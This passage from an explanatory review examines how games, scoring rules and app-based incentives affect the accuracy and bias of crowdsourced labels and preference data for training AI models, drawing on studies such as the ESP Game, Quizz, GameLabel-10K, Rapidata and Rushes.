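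What people said about the task was a poor guide to their work, as in Mekler and colleagues' painting experiment. When asked whether they would do the task again without pay, 7% of workers on the plain version said they would love to, compared with 23% of those given feedback and points and 33% of those given feedback and a partner. However, the partner version had fewer good ratings.

Awarding points for matching answers suits the sentence task because careful people will tend to agree on it. The researchers doubted whether their result would hold for tasks without a clear standard.

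Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014) tested feedback and rank separately, and on a much larger scale, using Quizz, a website with short multiple-choice quizzes on subjects such as disease symptoms and film directors. They recruited unpaid users through online advertisements. Some questions were check items, used to estimate each user's reliability, and others were questions the researchers wanted answered.

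The researchers judged each design partly by how much information users supplied, not just by how many questions they answered. For a question with two options, an answer from someone who is right with probability q provides

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

A user who is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information per answer, roughly 18 times as much as a user who is right 60% of the time (about 0.03 bits). A user who guesses at random provides none, however many questions they answer.

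Showing users the correct answer after each question worked best. It raised the number of answers by about 15% and the total information by about 23%. Telling them only whether they had been right had almost no effect on the number of answers, which suggests that users wanted to learn something. Showing a running total of correct answers raised the number of answers by about 9% but slightly reduced the information. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich think the running total encouraged people who knew little about the subject to keep going.

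A ranking by percentage of correct answers reduced participation. Users gave about 7% fewer answers and about 10% fewer correct ones, so the share that were correct fell slightly as well. Leaderboards had helped at first, when few people were on them. The researchers suspected that the top scores had become discouraging, and a small test with a leaderboard covering only the past week did increase participation. The effect of a leaderboard can therefore change over the life of a project even if nobody changes the design. (These percentages come from a statistical model that may overstate their certainty, because a few users answer far more questions than the rest.)

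When annotators label preferences, the requester has no correct answer to show them as feedback, and telling them what other people chose teaches them to predict other people's choices. In an experiment that Gamboa and colleagues attribute to Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), people rated the quality of images, which is partly a matter of opinion. Immediate feedback made the task more pleasant and the answers faster, but did not affect performance.

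### Players against paid workers

The experiments so far mostly drew both groups from the same pool of people. A requester may instead have to choose between hiring workers and building a game for people who already like playing. *To Play or Not to Play* (Krause and Kizilcec, 2015) compared these options on two tasks. In the simple task, people typed a keyword for a picture. In the complex task, they read a short news summary and, as in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, wrote a question that it answered.

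The players came from two gaming websites, Kongregate and Newgrounds, and the paid workers came from CrowdFlower. Judges rated the quality of each answer from 0 to 1 without knowing where it had come from. These ratings do not strictly measure accuracy, because many different questions could suit the same summary, but the judges largely agreed with each other.

On the complex task, players averaged 0.92 and paid workers 0.78. On the simple task, paid workers averaged slightly higher than players, but the difference was not significant. The paper gives the simple-task averages as 0.96 for paid workers and 0.92 for players in its introduction, but as 0.98 and 0.96 in its results.

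The statistics for the complex task contain an error too. The paper reports t = 1.21 with p < 0.001, but a t-value that small corresponds to a p-value of about 0.23. The printed averages and standard deviations, with 50 people in each group, give a different value:

t = (0.92 − 0.78) / √(0.09²/50 + 0.21²/50) ≈ 4.3

A t-value of 4.3 does fit the reported p-value, so the 1.21 is probably a misprint and the difference is unlikely to be chance.

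It is much less clear that playing caused the difference. People who visit gaming websites may differ from people who look for small paid jobs in age, education or command of English. The game also differed from the paid task in several other ways:

- Players had 30 seconds for each question, and paid workers had no time limit.
- Paid workers could revise poor answers, and had to reach a minimum automatic score to be paid.
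- Players could skip a summary and choose among categories and levels of difficulty.
- Players sometimes had a bonus round in which they picked the best of three questions by other players.

The first two differences seem to favour the paid workers, which makes the players' lead more impressive. But a time limit can also improve the remaining data, because players who could not think of a good question in 30 seconds, or who skipped the summary, may have left no answer for the judges to rate. The bonus round may also have helped players by showing them what good and bad questions looked like.

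The automatic score could have lowered the quality of the paid workers' work. It measured features such as spelling, grammar and variety of words, but not whether the summary answered the question. One low-rated answer from the paid group was "How did he even get here?", which is good English but could go with almost any news story. Workers whose pay depends on an automatic score have little reason to do more than it measures. Players received the same kind of score, but had no money at stake.

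Other comparisons have not found such an advantage for players. Feyisetan and colleagues describe two, by Thaler and colleagues (2012) and Jurgens and Navigli (2014), in which games and paid tasks gave results of similar quality. Jurgens and Navigli's game cost 63% less than the paid tasks, even including development, but it took two weeks to collect what paid workers supplied in hours.

### How dropout can raise accuracy

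Krause and Kizilcec suspect that their result has more to do with who kept playing than with how people played, because players are freer than paid workers to drop a task they dislike. In ten days, the simple game attracted 837 players and the complex one 238, although both had similar ratings on the gaming sites. The people who chose to write questions about the news may have been unusually good at it.

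Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich observed this kind of selection directly. Unpaid Quizz users who got many questions wrong tended to leave early, while those who knew the subject stayed and answered more. The researchers then paid people to take the same kind of quiz, some on Mechanical Turk at five cents a question and others by the hour on the job site oDesk, with bonuses for good scores. Most of these workers did barely better than guessing but kept answering. The best worker got 68% right over 40 questions.

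Participants were selected before they saw any questions, because the researchers aimed advertisements at people interested in the subject. About 35% of those who clicked on these advertisements went on to answer at least one question, compared with 13% for an untargeted campaign on the same budget. The targeted users also gave better answers. The comparison with paid workers is therefore partly a comparison between people interested in the subject and people looking for work.

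An example with invented numbers shows how much dropout alone can change label accuracy. Suppose 100 people start a task. Half of them are right 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, regardless of how the task looks or what it pays. In the paid version, everyone labels 40 items. In the unpaid version, the more accurate half label 40 items each, but the less accurate half get bored and leave after five.

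The unpaid version then yields 2,000 labels from the stronger half, 1,800 of them right, and 250 from the weaker half, 150 of them right. Its overall accuracy is 1,950/2,250, or about 87%, compared with 75% for the paid version.

| What the researchers count | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Every label | 75% | 87% |
| Only people who gave at least ten labels | 75% | 90% |
| Everyone's first five labels | 75% | 75% |

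The middle row is relevant to Krause and Kizilcec because they analysed only people who had given at least ten responses. Players of the complex game averaged about 10.5 responses each, so this rule probably excluded a large share of them. In the example, the same rule removes every weak player and no weak workers, which creates a gap of 15 points. Krause and Kizilcec found a gap of 14 points. Dropout could explain their whole result, but the example does not show that it does.

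The last row of the table suggests a better analysis. Researchers can randomly assign people to the game or the plain task, then compare the labels that everyone gave before many had left. A difference in those early labels would show that the game changed how people label, while one that appears only later could come from dropout, practice or tiredness. Researchers should also report how many people left each version and how accurate those people had been.

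A requester who only wants accurate labels may not care why a game improves them. If the game reliably drives away people who are bad at finding cars, the labels are better and the requester saves the cost of check items. But dropout works this well only when people can tell that they are doing badly. Quizz users were more likely to leave after a wrong answer. Annotators comparing chatbot replies usually get no sign that they are doing badly, so they will leave for other reasons, such as disliking competition or finding the replies dull.

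In preference labelling, this kind of dropout can change the result without making it more accurate. Suppose half of 100 annotators like brief replies and choose the briefer one 80% of the time, while the other half choose it 30% of the time. If everyone labels 40 pairs, annotators choose the briefer reply 55% of the time overall. If those who like brief replies find the game tiresome and leave after five pairs, that figure falls to about 36%, so the data show an overall preference for longer replies even though no annotator's preference has changed.

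Giving each person equal weight, instead of each label, would bring the figure back to 55%. This works only if the people who left early gave enough labels to show their preferences, and it cannot correct for people who saw an invitation to a game and never started.

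## Scoring annotators by agreement

A scoring rule can shift preference data even if no annotators drop out or change their minds about what kind of task it is, because it can give them a reason to report one answer instead of another. Output agreement, which rewards annotators for giving the same answer as someone else, is especially likely to do this. It appeals to requesters who have no right answer to score against. *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* notes that the requester and the marketplace may both know too little about a task to judge the answers, whereas rewards for agreeing with a peer need no outside check.

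### How the ESP Game works

The ESP Game is the best-known use of output agreement. Von Ahn and Dabbish (2004), in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, describe how a round works:

1. The server pairs two people at random and shows them the same picture. They cannot communicate and do not know who their partner is.
2. Each player types words without seeing the other's guesses. One might try "purse", "bag" and "brown", while the other tries "handbag" and then "purse".
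3. Once both have typed the same word, they score points, the word becomes a label, and the next picture appears.
4. The pair has two and a half minutes for 15 pictures and earns a large bonus for matching on all of them. They can skip a picture only if both choose to pass.
5. When the picture comes up again for other players, the agreed word is "taboo", so they have to match on something else. A picture can have up to six taboo words.

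The game's designers told players to "think like each other" and never asked them to describe the picture. They reasoned that the picture was the only thing the partners had in common, so the easiest way to match would be to type something related to it.

This mostly worked. In four months of 2003, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. Fifteen people who had not played looked at 20 of the pictures, each with the first six words players had agreed on. On average, they would have used 5.1 of the six words to describe the picture to someone who could not see it, and thought 0.1 had nothing to do with it. Another 15 people typed six words of their own for each picture, and the three words they typed most often for each one were always among the game's labels.

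These tests show that the labels were relevant, but not that they were specific. A rule that rewards matching would probably produce the words most people think of first.

### Why the common word wins

Suppose both players can see that a picture shows an oak. One thinks her partner has an 80% chance of typing "tree" and a 10% chance of typing "oak". If a match earns 100 points, "tree" earns her 80 points on average and "oak" earns her 10. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) uses the same example to explain why a player who recognises an oak has no reason to say so.

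Google ran its own version, the Google Image Labeler, and tried to fix the problem by giving 50 to 150 points for a match, depending on how specific the word was. With the probabilities above, guessing "tree" would then earn 0.8 × 50 = 40 points on average, and "oak" only 0.1 × 150 = 15. A match on "oak" would have to be worth more than 400 points to make it the better guess. A partner who reasons the same way will type "tree" even more often and "oak" even less.

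*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) works out what happens when both players think like this. In the model, each player first chooses how much effort to make. A low-effort player thinks only of common words, while a high-effort player draws on every word that fits the picture. Each player then decides what order to type their words in.

A simplified version with one guess each shows the main result. Suppose high-effort players type "tree" 50% of the time, "leaves" 25% and "oak" 25%. Low-effort players never think of "oak", so they type "tree" two thirds of the time and "leaves" one third. The chance of a match is then:

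| | Partner makes low effort | Partner makes high effort |
|---|---|---|
| You make low effort | 56% | 42% |
| You make high effort | 42% | 38% |

Low effort gives the better chance whatever the partner does, even though high effort carries no penalty in the calculation. In the full model, Jain and Parkes prove that if both players want to match as early as possible, making low effort and typing their most common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The result holds unless all words are equally common.

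If players instead care only about matching on rare words, and not about speed, typing the most common words first becomes a losing strategy and starting with the rarest becomes an equilibrium. High effort is also an equilibrium if word frequencies resemble those of English and the points for rarer words rise in suitable steps. A different scoring rule could therefore produce different labels from the same people playing what they see as the same game. However, these results are theoretical, and Jain and Parkes do not show which strategies players used.

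Players can also match on words that have nothing to do with the picture. If everyone typed "a" every time, everyone would match. Von Ahn and Dabbish guarded against this with random pairing and with recordings of earlier games, which could stand in for a partner if such a strategy spread. In Google's version, some players adopted a list of irrelevant words, including "abrasives" and "congenita", after seeing them among their partners' answers, and Google had to filter the words out.

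### A robot that never saw the pictures

To find out how predictable the labels were, Robertson and colleagues built a robot that played the Google Image Labeler without using the pictures. It predicted the next likely word from the taboo words and statistics from earlier games. In one round, the taboo words were "car" and "suv", and the robot tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck".

Over 205 games and 1,335 pictures, the robot matched its human partner on 69% of the pictures. On the 1,105 pictures that had taboo words, it matched on 81%. The matching word was typically the second or third that the partner had typed, so the partners had not yet run out of sensible ideas.

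The researchers conclude that players can agree without understanding the picture. But the robot could do this only because other people had already looked at the picture. Judging by the figures, it matched on only about one in nine of the 230 pictures without taboo words. The first label therefore depended on someone seeing the picture, and later labels added less and less.

Robertson and colleagues measured how much information each label added as −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability their statistical model assigned to the word. The first label for a picture added 9.2 bits on average and the fifth added 7.5. Within a single round, however, a player's first guess carried 8.7 bits and guesses from the fifth onwards carried 11.7. Players began with obvious words and moved on to informative ones only if the obvious ones didn't match. Because the round ended at the first match, the game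 seldom recorded the informative words.

In Jain and Parkes's equilibrium, players start with the most common words, but people might do so without any scoring. Some of the predictability also comes from what the pictures show. Of the pictures labelled "clouds", 68% were also labelled "sky", and most pictures of clouds show some sky. The study had no comparison group that described the same pictures without having to match anyone, so it cannot show how much of the predictability came from the scoring rule.

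The paper does show that Google's extra points were too small to matter much. It compared a version of the robot designed to maximize matches with one designed to maximize points, and the two chose the same first word 95% of the time.

Robertson and colleagues suggest giving points in proportion to −log₂(p) instead. Even this may not make a rare word the better choice for a single guess. If the partner types each word as often as the model predicts, a word with a probability of 25% earns 2 points for a match and is worth 0.5 on average, while a word with a probability of 1% earns 6.6 points but is worth only 0.07. The change would work better if players lost nothing by trying the rare word first, as Jain and Parkes assume. Robertson and colleagues also suggest addressing speed directly by making players wait perhaps ten seconds before an obvious word such as "black" can count as a match.

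### Stereotypes in the labels

When two strangers easily think of the same word, that word may be a stereotype. *Crowdsourcing Stereotypes* (Otterbacher, 2015) examined bias in the language of labels from a game with a purpose. Otterbacher later summarized this line of work as showing that people described pictures of women in more subjective and evaluative language than they used for pictures of men.

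Recording only the matches could exaggerate such a difference even if the scoring did not affect what anyone typed. Suppose 30% of players type "pretty" for a picture of a woman and 10% do so for a picture of a man. The chance that two random partners both type it is 9% for the woman and 1% for the man. If no partners match on another word first, a threefold difference in what people typed becomes a ninefold difference in the labels.

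Stereotypes also appear without scoring, so scoring cannot be their only cause. In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to describe a picture of a smiling bartender, firefighter or police officer, with no points and no partner. Half of the tasks also showed three "popular tags", "smile", "strong" and "clever", which Otterbacher had made up and used for every picture. The analysis covered 1,260 descriptions by white native English speakers.

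Without the tags, workers used more subjective words for white bartenders than for black ones, but Otterbacher found no such difference for the other two jobs, or between pictures of men and women. With the tags, workers also used more subjective words for men than for women among the bartenders and firefighters. White male workers used more subjective words for pictures of white men than for pictures of anyone else. Seeing what others had supposedly written seems to have brought out more bias in workers, although they gained nothing by copying it.

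This evidence is suggestive at best. There was only one photograph for each combination of job, race and gender, so a difference between groups could come from one person's expression or the look of one bar. The gender difference was also the opposite of the one in Otterbacher's earlier work. According to the theory behind the experiment, people use more abstract language for those who fit their expectations. That would explain the result for firefighters, but not why workers used more subjective words for male bartenders, since slightly more than half of American bartenders are women.

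### What matching does to preferences

Two players who match on "tree" instead of "oak" produce a vague but true label, but an annotator who reports a preference in order to match other people can produce a false one. Suppose 65% of annotators prefer reply A, 35% prefer reply B, and everyone knows this. Each annotator earns ten cents for choosing the same reply as the majority. Those who prefer B earn ten cents for reporting A and nothing for reporting B. If they all report A, the data will show that 100% of annotators prefer A.

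A milder rule pays annotators for matching one other person chosen at random. If everyone else is honest, reporting A earns 6.5 cents on average and reporting B earns 3.5, so someone who prefers B gains three cents by misreporting. Once half of the people who prefer B have switched, 82.5% report A and the gain from switching is 6.5 cents, which gives the remaining half more reason to follow. Everyone reporting B would also be stable, since nobody could gain by being the only one to report A.

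In practice, several things would limit the shift. Some annotators will not lie for a few cents. Others will not know which reply is more popular and may assume that most people share their taste, in which case they will report their preference honestly. The shift should therefore be largest on pairs where annotators think they know the popular answer. If they wrongly believe that most people like long replies, they may choose the longer one even if most of them privately prefer the shorter.

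A developer who needs only the winner of each pair loses little if the annotators have guessed the majority correctly, but one who wants to know how divided people are loses that information altogether. The developer would not see the problem in agreement statistics, because scoring by agreement raises agreement whether or not it improves the labels.

Some payment schemes are designed to reward matching without pulling annotators towards the popular answer. The peer truth serum, for example, pays more for a match on an answer that is expected to be less common. Suppose 65% of annotators are expected to choose A and 35% B, and a match pays five cents divided by the answer's expected share, which is 7.7 cents for A and 14.3 cents for B. If those shares are correct and everyone else is honest, both answers earn five cents on average. Someone who prefers B may suspect that it is a little more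 popular than expected. If she puts its share at 40%, she expects 5.7 cents for reporting B and 4.6 cents for A, so the honest answer pays better.

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, tested this scheme on biases that many workers share, which pooling their answers cannot remove. They report that it corrected the biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%. The tasks had right answers, so the result does not show that the scheme would make people report their tastes honestly. A requester would also need a good estimate of the split for every pair before collecting any labels. In the example above, the annotators would earn the most if they all agreed to report B.

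### Agreement in paid human feedback

Little is public about how companies pay, select and dismiss annotators, but agreement clearly plays some part. Discarding outlying judgments, as NVIDIA's researchers did for HelpSteer2, changes the data but gives annotators no reason to change their answers unless they know about it. Removing annotators who often disagree, as NVIDIA's vendor did, may change how the rest answer, because they may work out why their colleagues were removed.

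Removing annotators for low agreement can also shift the data even when nobody misreports. In the 65 to 35 example, suppose the same people are in the minority on every pair. Those who prefer A will agree with a random colleague about 65% of the time, and those who prefer B about 35%. A vendor who dismisses everyone below 50% will remove the whole minority, however carefully they read. Real annotators are in the minority on some pairs but not others, so the effect would usually be smaller. It would be largest when annotators differ consistently in taste, such as when some prefer brief replies.

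Scoring annotators against an expert may be more common than scoring them against each other. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call expert checks the industry's "workhorse" for quality control, but argue that they work poorly for preferences because an annotator can disagree with the expert for good reasons. It is less clear whether leading developers pay bonuses for agreement.

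Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators give the same answer when a pair is repeated. This can require fewer checks than comparing their answers with an expert's. Suppose a careful annotator agrees with the expert on 60% of close pairs and gives the same answer on 90% of repeated pairs, while someone who clicks at random scores 50% on both. To have an 80% chance of telling the two apart, the requester would need nearly 200 expert checks but only about ten repeated pairs.

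Scoring annotators on self-consistency gives them no reason to copy the majority, but it also rewards any simple habit. An annotator who always picks the longer reply will be perfectly consistent without reading either one. Swapping the two replies when a pair is repeated would catch someone who always picks the left-hand reply, but not someone who always picks the longer one.

### Scoring against hidden expert answers

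A game can also score players by their agreement with experts instead of with each other. *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-Line Segmentation* (Jin, Duggan and colleagues, 2023) used DiagnosUs, a phone app where people compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. Players drew lines over B-lines, streaks in a lung ultrasound that indicate congestion.

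Five experts first marked 400 ultrasound frames, which players then saw in random order. On half of the frames, the app scored the player's lines against the experts' consensus and showed the correct ones. It gave no feedback on the other half. Players could not tell in advance which kind of frame they were seeing, so the best way to climb the leaderboard was to try to draw the experts' lines every time. In 60 hours, two contests with prize pools of $100 each attracted 214 people and produced 21,154 annotations, for about one cent in prize money per annotation.

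For each frame without feedback, the researchers merged five annotations from the players with the best recent scores. They used 1,000 of the 13,939 annotations of those frames, from 46 people. They compared the merged lines, and each expert's lines, with the consensus of the other four experts. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the lines coincide, the merged lines scored 0.755 and individual experts averaged 0.643. The merged lines were also closer to the experts' count of B-lines.

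The comparison favours the players in two ways. It is between five merged annotations and one expert's, and merging removes some individual errors. The players had also practised with feedback based on the same experts' answers. After practice, individual players came close to the average expert but did not do better. No group did the task without the game, so the study cannot show what the leaderboard or the prizes added. Three of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, which makes the app, and one of them is its chief executive.

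Still, the scoring rule suits the task. Guessing what other players will draw doesn't help a player unless those players are right. The experts' own lines often differed, so their consensus is partly a convention, but the players are there to learn that convention. For example, the instructions told them to mark several merged streaks with a single line down the middle.

The same rule would work badly for questions of taste. Suppose the expert prefers reply B in the 65 to 35 example. Annotators who want the prize will learn to choose what the expert likes, and the recorded share for A could fall from 65% towards zero. This could reverse the popular view, which matching the majority would only have exaggerated. That is acceptable to a developer who wants annotators to apply the expert's guidelines, but not to one who wants to know what people prefer.

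### Telling the scoring apart from the game

The ESP Game's labels cannot show whether playing a game or having to match a partner led people to choose such common words. Huang and Fu's sentence-rating experiment has a similar limitation. Ratings were better when people earned points for matching, but the points may also have made the task feel more like a game.

Chen, Horton and Shaw, in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared 14 ways of motivating raters. Some changed the payment, with rewards for agreement or penalties for disagreement. Others changed only the message, such as a personal appeal with a photograph or a question about whether it is important to do a job well. They concluded that incentives worked better than appeals. This suggests that scoring may influence raters more than wording does, but none of the 14 simply described the work as a game.

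A direct test would vary the description and the scoring independently. Chance would decide whether annotators read that the task was a game or a job for a client, and whether they received flat pay or a bonus for matching the majority. Average pay would be the same in all four groups, with no timer or leaderboard. The researchers would use pairs on which about 65% of a separate group had already chosen A with no bonus at stake. The share reporting A might then follow one of these invented patterns:

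| What matters | Job, flat pay | Job, bonus | Game, flat pay | Game, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scoring | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Only the reading | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| The scoring, and more so in a game | 65% | 80% | 65% | 90% |

The pattern in the bottom row is plausible because bluffing is a normal part of many games. Someone who would feel dishonest misreporting a preference to a client might see the same answer as good play in a game. The opposite pattern is also possible if people care more about the money when they are doing a job.

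Afterwards, the researchers would ask everyone which reply they liked and which they thought most people would choose, with no bonus for either answer. Annotators who had reported A but now said they liked B would probably have chosen A to raise their score. If the bonus also changed which reply people said they liked, it might have affected how they read the replies, or they might just want to appear consistent with their earlier answers.

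With one judgment from each person, about 135 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 80%. Showing that the bonus has a larger effect in the game than in the job would take about 550 people in each of the four groups, assuming the effects in the bottom row, where the bonus adds 25 percentage points in the game and 15 in the job.

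## Preference data collected inside games and mobile apps

Several projects already collect preferences from people who came to play rather than to label. Some reward people in a game or app for answering questions about AI outputs. Others use the choices people make while playing as labels.

### Comparing pictures for game currency

Many free phone games reward players for watching an advert. In *GameLabel-10K*, Zhou (2024) replaced some of these adverts in Armchair Commander, a strategy game about historical wars, with a labelling task. Players saw a prompt (the text that tells an image generator what to draw) and two pictures, and chose one. After five pairs they received game currency. Over three weeks, 188 players gave more than 16,000 answers. About 6,000 of these were for check items, leaving slightly under 10,000 preference labels. Zhou estimates that the experiment cost the game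 about $8 in lost advertising revenue.

It is less clear which question the players were answering. Their instructions, shown in a slideshow, were to select the picture that best matched the prompt, but Zhou describes the same step as selecting "the higher quality image". The players may never have seen that phrase, but the two questions can have different answers. For example, one prompt asked for an alien sitting on a rug in the style of a crayon drawing. A clumsy crayon drawing of exactly that would match the prompt better than a beautiful oil painting of an alien standing next to a rug, but the painting may well be the higher quality image.

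Each check item tested whether players paid attention to the prompt by pairing a picture generated from it with one generated from an entirely different prompt. New players began with these items and saw fewer of them if they did well. The system permanently removed players who did badly, and they went back to watching adverts. Zhou calculated accuracy only from the check items, and players earned currency according to that accuracy. A player who noticed that only the pairs with a picture that obviously didn't match the prompt affected the reward could have earned the full amount while choosing at random on the rest.

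The average player was right on 74% of the check items. Because the system soon removed the worst players, the average label came from someone who was right 83% of the time. Zhou suspects that many players did not read the prompt in detail. A rough calculation shows how common this could have been. Suppose players always got a check item right if they read the prompt, and had a 50% chance if they didn't. If r is the share of answers that players gave after reading the prompt, then

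r + 0.5 × (1 − r) = 0.83

and r is 0.66. About a third of the answers would have come from players who had not read the prompt. The true share is probably lower, because some players will have read the prompt and still chosen wrongly. Zhou found that they often struggled with prompts about obscure celebrities, historical figures or unfamiliar art styles.

Zhou proposes a delay before players can submit an answer and recommends recording how long they take, which this project did not do. Researchers can also record reading more directly. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked paid participants' mouse movements over the words as they compared chatbot replies. Phone players have no mouse, but a game could hide the prompt until the player taps on it and record the tap.

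A few players supplied much of the data. Sixteen of the 188 gave nearly half of the answers, and one labelled more than 2,000 pairs. The average was about 87 answers per player, with a standard deviation of about 194. From these figures one can work out how many equally active players would produce the same concentration:

188 / (1 + (194 / 87)²) ≈ 31

If the most active player always chose the better-looking picture, that habit would determine about an eighth of all the answers. Zhou did not ask players why they took part or what they thought they were doing. Players who saw the task as part of the game had a reason to care about the currency, and so about the check items. Players had also learned from the slideshow that a study would use their labels, which gave those who saw the task as research a reason to read every prompt.

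Zhou also trained the image generator on the pictures that players preferred and reports that it followed prompts better afterwards. Zhou supports this with example pictures rather than a measurement. A second copy trained on the pictures that players rejected would have been a useful comparison, because an equal improvement in that copy would have ruled out the players' choices as the cause.

### Answering a question instead of watching an advert

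Rapidata sells a similar exchange as a service. People using mobile apps can choose to answer a few short questions instead of watching an advert. VentureBeat names Duolingo and Candy Crush as examples. Rapidata's chief executive told VentureBeat that 50% to 60% of users choose the questions and that the network reaches 15 to 20 million people. In late 2026, Rapidata claimed over 32 million vetted people in one part of its website and over 10 million users in another.

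App users receive no money. Rapidata argues that voluntary participation reduces the bias that incentives cause and produces more natural answers. Users can't earn more by cheating, but they still have an incentive to answer, because answering gets them out of an advert. VentureBeat writes that the platform "gamifies" RLHF, although accounts of the platform mention no points or levels. Someone between two rounds of Candy Crush may see the questions as something to get through before the next round, rather than as a game or a job, and would then naturally rush them.

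Rapidata tries to prevent this. In the company's 2024 study, anyone who answered faster than a minimum time had to wait five seconds before continuing. But sessions are designed to be short. According to Rapidata's guide for clients, users have 25 seconds for all the tasks in a session. A person reading 240 words a minute can read 100 words in that time, which is not enough to read two 150-word chatbot replies. The company's website recommends the service for short tasks rather than long expert annotation, but its documentation also suggests "Which response is more helpful?" as a question for comparing language models' replies.

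The guide also advises clients to write instructions that can be interpreted in only one way, and not to combine several criteria in one question. Yet in one of its own examples, users choose which image "has more glitches and is more likely to be AI generated". These criteria can conflict, since a glossy portrait with perfect skin may look more artificial than a snapshot in which somebody has six fingers. The user then has to decide which criterion to apply.

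In *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen of Rapidata compared four image generators on 282 prompts. They collected more than two million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries. The results varied with the question. Some people chose the picture they preferred. Others judged coherence, choosing the picture that was more plausible and had fewer odd or impossible-looking things in it. A third group chose the picture that better reflected a caption, which only they saw. A session on preference or coherence contained up to three tasks and took 12.5 seconds on average.

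| Generator | Score on preference | Score on coherence | Score on match to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 | 27.36 |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 | 26.76 |
| MidJourney | 23.98 | 23.37 | 24.48 |
| Stable Diffusion | 21.99 | 24.09 | 21.40 |

Stable Diffusion came last on preference but second on coherence. The scores come from a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which a generator's predicted share of the votes against another is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. Stable Diffusion's predicted share against DALL-E 3 is 21.99 / (21.99 + 24.17) = 47.6% on preference and 51.2% on coherence, so a shift of less than four percentage points reversed the order of the two generators.

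This reversal may not be genuine, however. The researchers later discovered that an error had corrupted 19 of the 282 prompts for Stable Diffusion (6.7%), so the model produced bland or senseless pictures for them. They consider the effect negligible, but a bland picture can lose on preference even if it contains nothing impossible. If the corrupted pictures won none of the preference votes and half of the coherence votes, they would create a gap of about 3.4 points between the two questions, nearly as large as the one above.

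The comparison between Flux.1 and DALL-E 3 is safer because the error hardly affects it. The scores imply that Flux.1 would win 55.3% of votes on preference but only 50.6% on matching the caption. The question people are asked therefore matters, although those who judged the match also had extra information.

People who treat a labelling task as a game could answer a different question from the one on the screen. A user who sees two AI pictures for a few seconds in the middle of a puzzle game might take them for another puzzle and look for the mistake. The user would then vote for the more coherent picture, although the question was which one they preferred. If many users did this, the preference ranking would favour generators that make few visible errors over those whose pictures people like most.

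Such misunderstandings would matter more if nobody had time to look for them. Rapidata's chief executive told VentureBeat that a few clients send outputs to users during training and apply the answers immediately. These developers have less opportunity to inspect a batch of labels before training a model on it.

### Choosing what happens next in a story

*Rushes* (Xu, Leandro et al., 2026) collected preferences from the choices players made in six branching stories, without asking them to evaluate anything. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to write the stories. At each branching point, the player chose what should happen next, usually from four options. The players were unpaid and came from Xbox Insiders, a programme for people who volunteer to test new releases. A consent page told them that the researchers would log their choices and might publish them. In total, 8,167 players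 made 44,226 choices.

The researchers argue that these choices are more natural than ordinary preference labels because the players took part for enjoyment, with no instructions to follow or client to satisfy. Xu and colleagues also cite LiteraryTaste, a project on creative writing, which found that people's survey answers often failed to predict their choices. Players also face the consequences of a choice in the next scene, while annotators move on to an unrelated pair. The pictures and narration may also have drawn players into the story and discouraged them from skimming the text.

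This is a strong case if the developer wants to know what people enjoy, but a weaker one if the aim is to learn what they value. Suppose a guard catches the hero stealing medicine, and the player can have the hero fight, surrender, offer a bribe or run. A player who chooses the fight may think it makes the best scene, believe the hero would never surrender, or want to see what happens. None of these reasons implies that the player approves of attacking guards. As in Fine's study of role-playing games, the person, the player and the character can have different reasons.

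Xu and colleagues mostly describe what they measured as engagement, meaning fun and interest, which avoids this problem. But they also present the dataset as a test for pluralistic alignment, the aim of adapting models to people's different values. The results offer limited support for that use. Always predicting the most popular option was right for 36.4% of choices, compared with 25.4% for random guessing. A method that also used the player's earlier choices was right for 37.7%. Most of what the researchers could predict was therefore common to all players, as one would expect if some options make better stories. Personal taste may matter more than these figures suggest, because the average player made only about five choices, too few to show much about that player's preferences.

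Predictions were more accurate when players had already made choices in the same story (38.9%) than when all their earlier choices came from other stories (29.1%). The researchers conclude that preferences depend heavily on context, so someone who likes action in science fiction may not want it in a mystery. But part of the gap may arise because players with no history in a story are usually near its beginning, and early choices were harder to predict for everyone. Guessing the most popular option was right about 30% of the time at the first decision and 42% of the time at the fifth.

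Players who tried at least two of the stories were slightly harder to predict from their own history than those who played only one (36.8% against 38.4%). Xu and colleagues suggest that keen players may have been exploring, which would mean some choices reflect curiosity rather than liking. That is plausible, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers turn each choice into several pairs for training. A player who picks the fight produces three labels, which rank fighting above surrendering, bribing and running. A model trained on these labels might write exciting stories, but the labels would be a poor basis for advising someone stopped by a real guard. Xu and colleagues warn against generalising from English-speaking gamers to other people.

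The researchers could find out what the choices mean by changing the question at some branching points. Half the players would see "What should happen next?" and the other half would see "What would you do?" Large differences between the two groups' answers would suggest that players had been choosing as storytellers.

### Picking the funniest card

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) uses records from an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game known for offensive jokes in which players complete a sentence with a card. In the online version, one person sees the sentence and ten cards, and picks the funniest. People played for entertainment, not as recruited annotators. The raw data contain 148,497 rounds from November 2023 to April 2025.

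Reading the task as a game causes less trouble here than in the other projects, because players are looking for the funniest card and the researchers also want to know which card is funniest. But the choices show only what is funniest in this game, which rewards jokes that would be shocking elsewhere. A system trained on them might do well in the game but write inappropriate jokes for a wedding speech.

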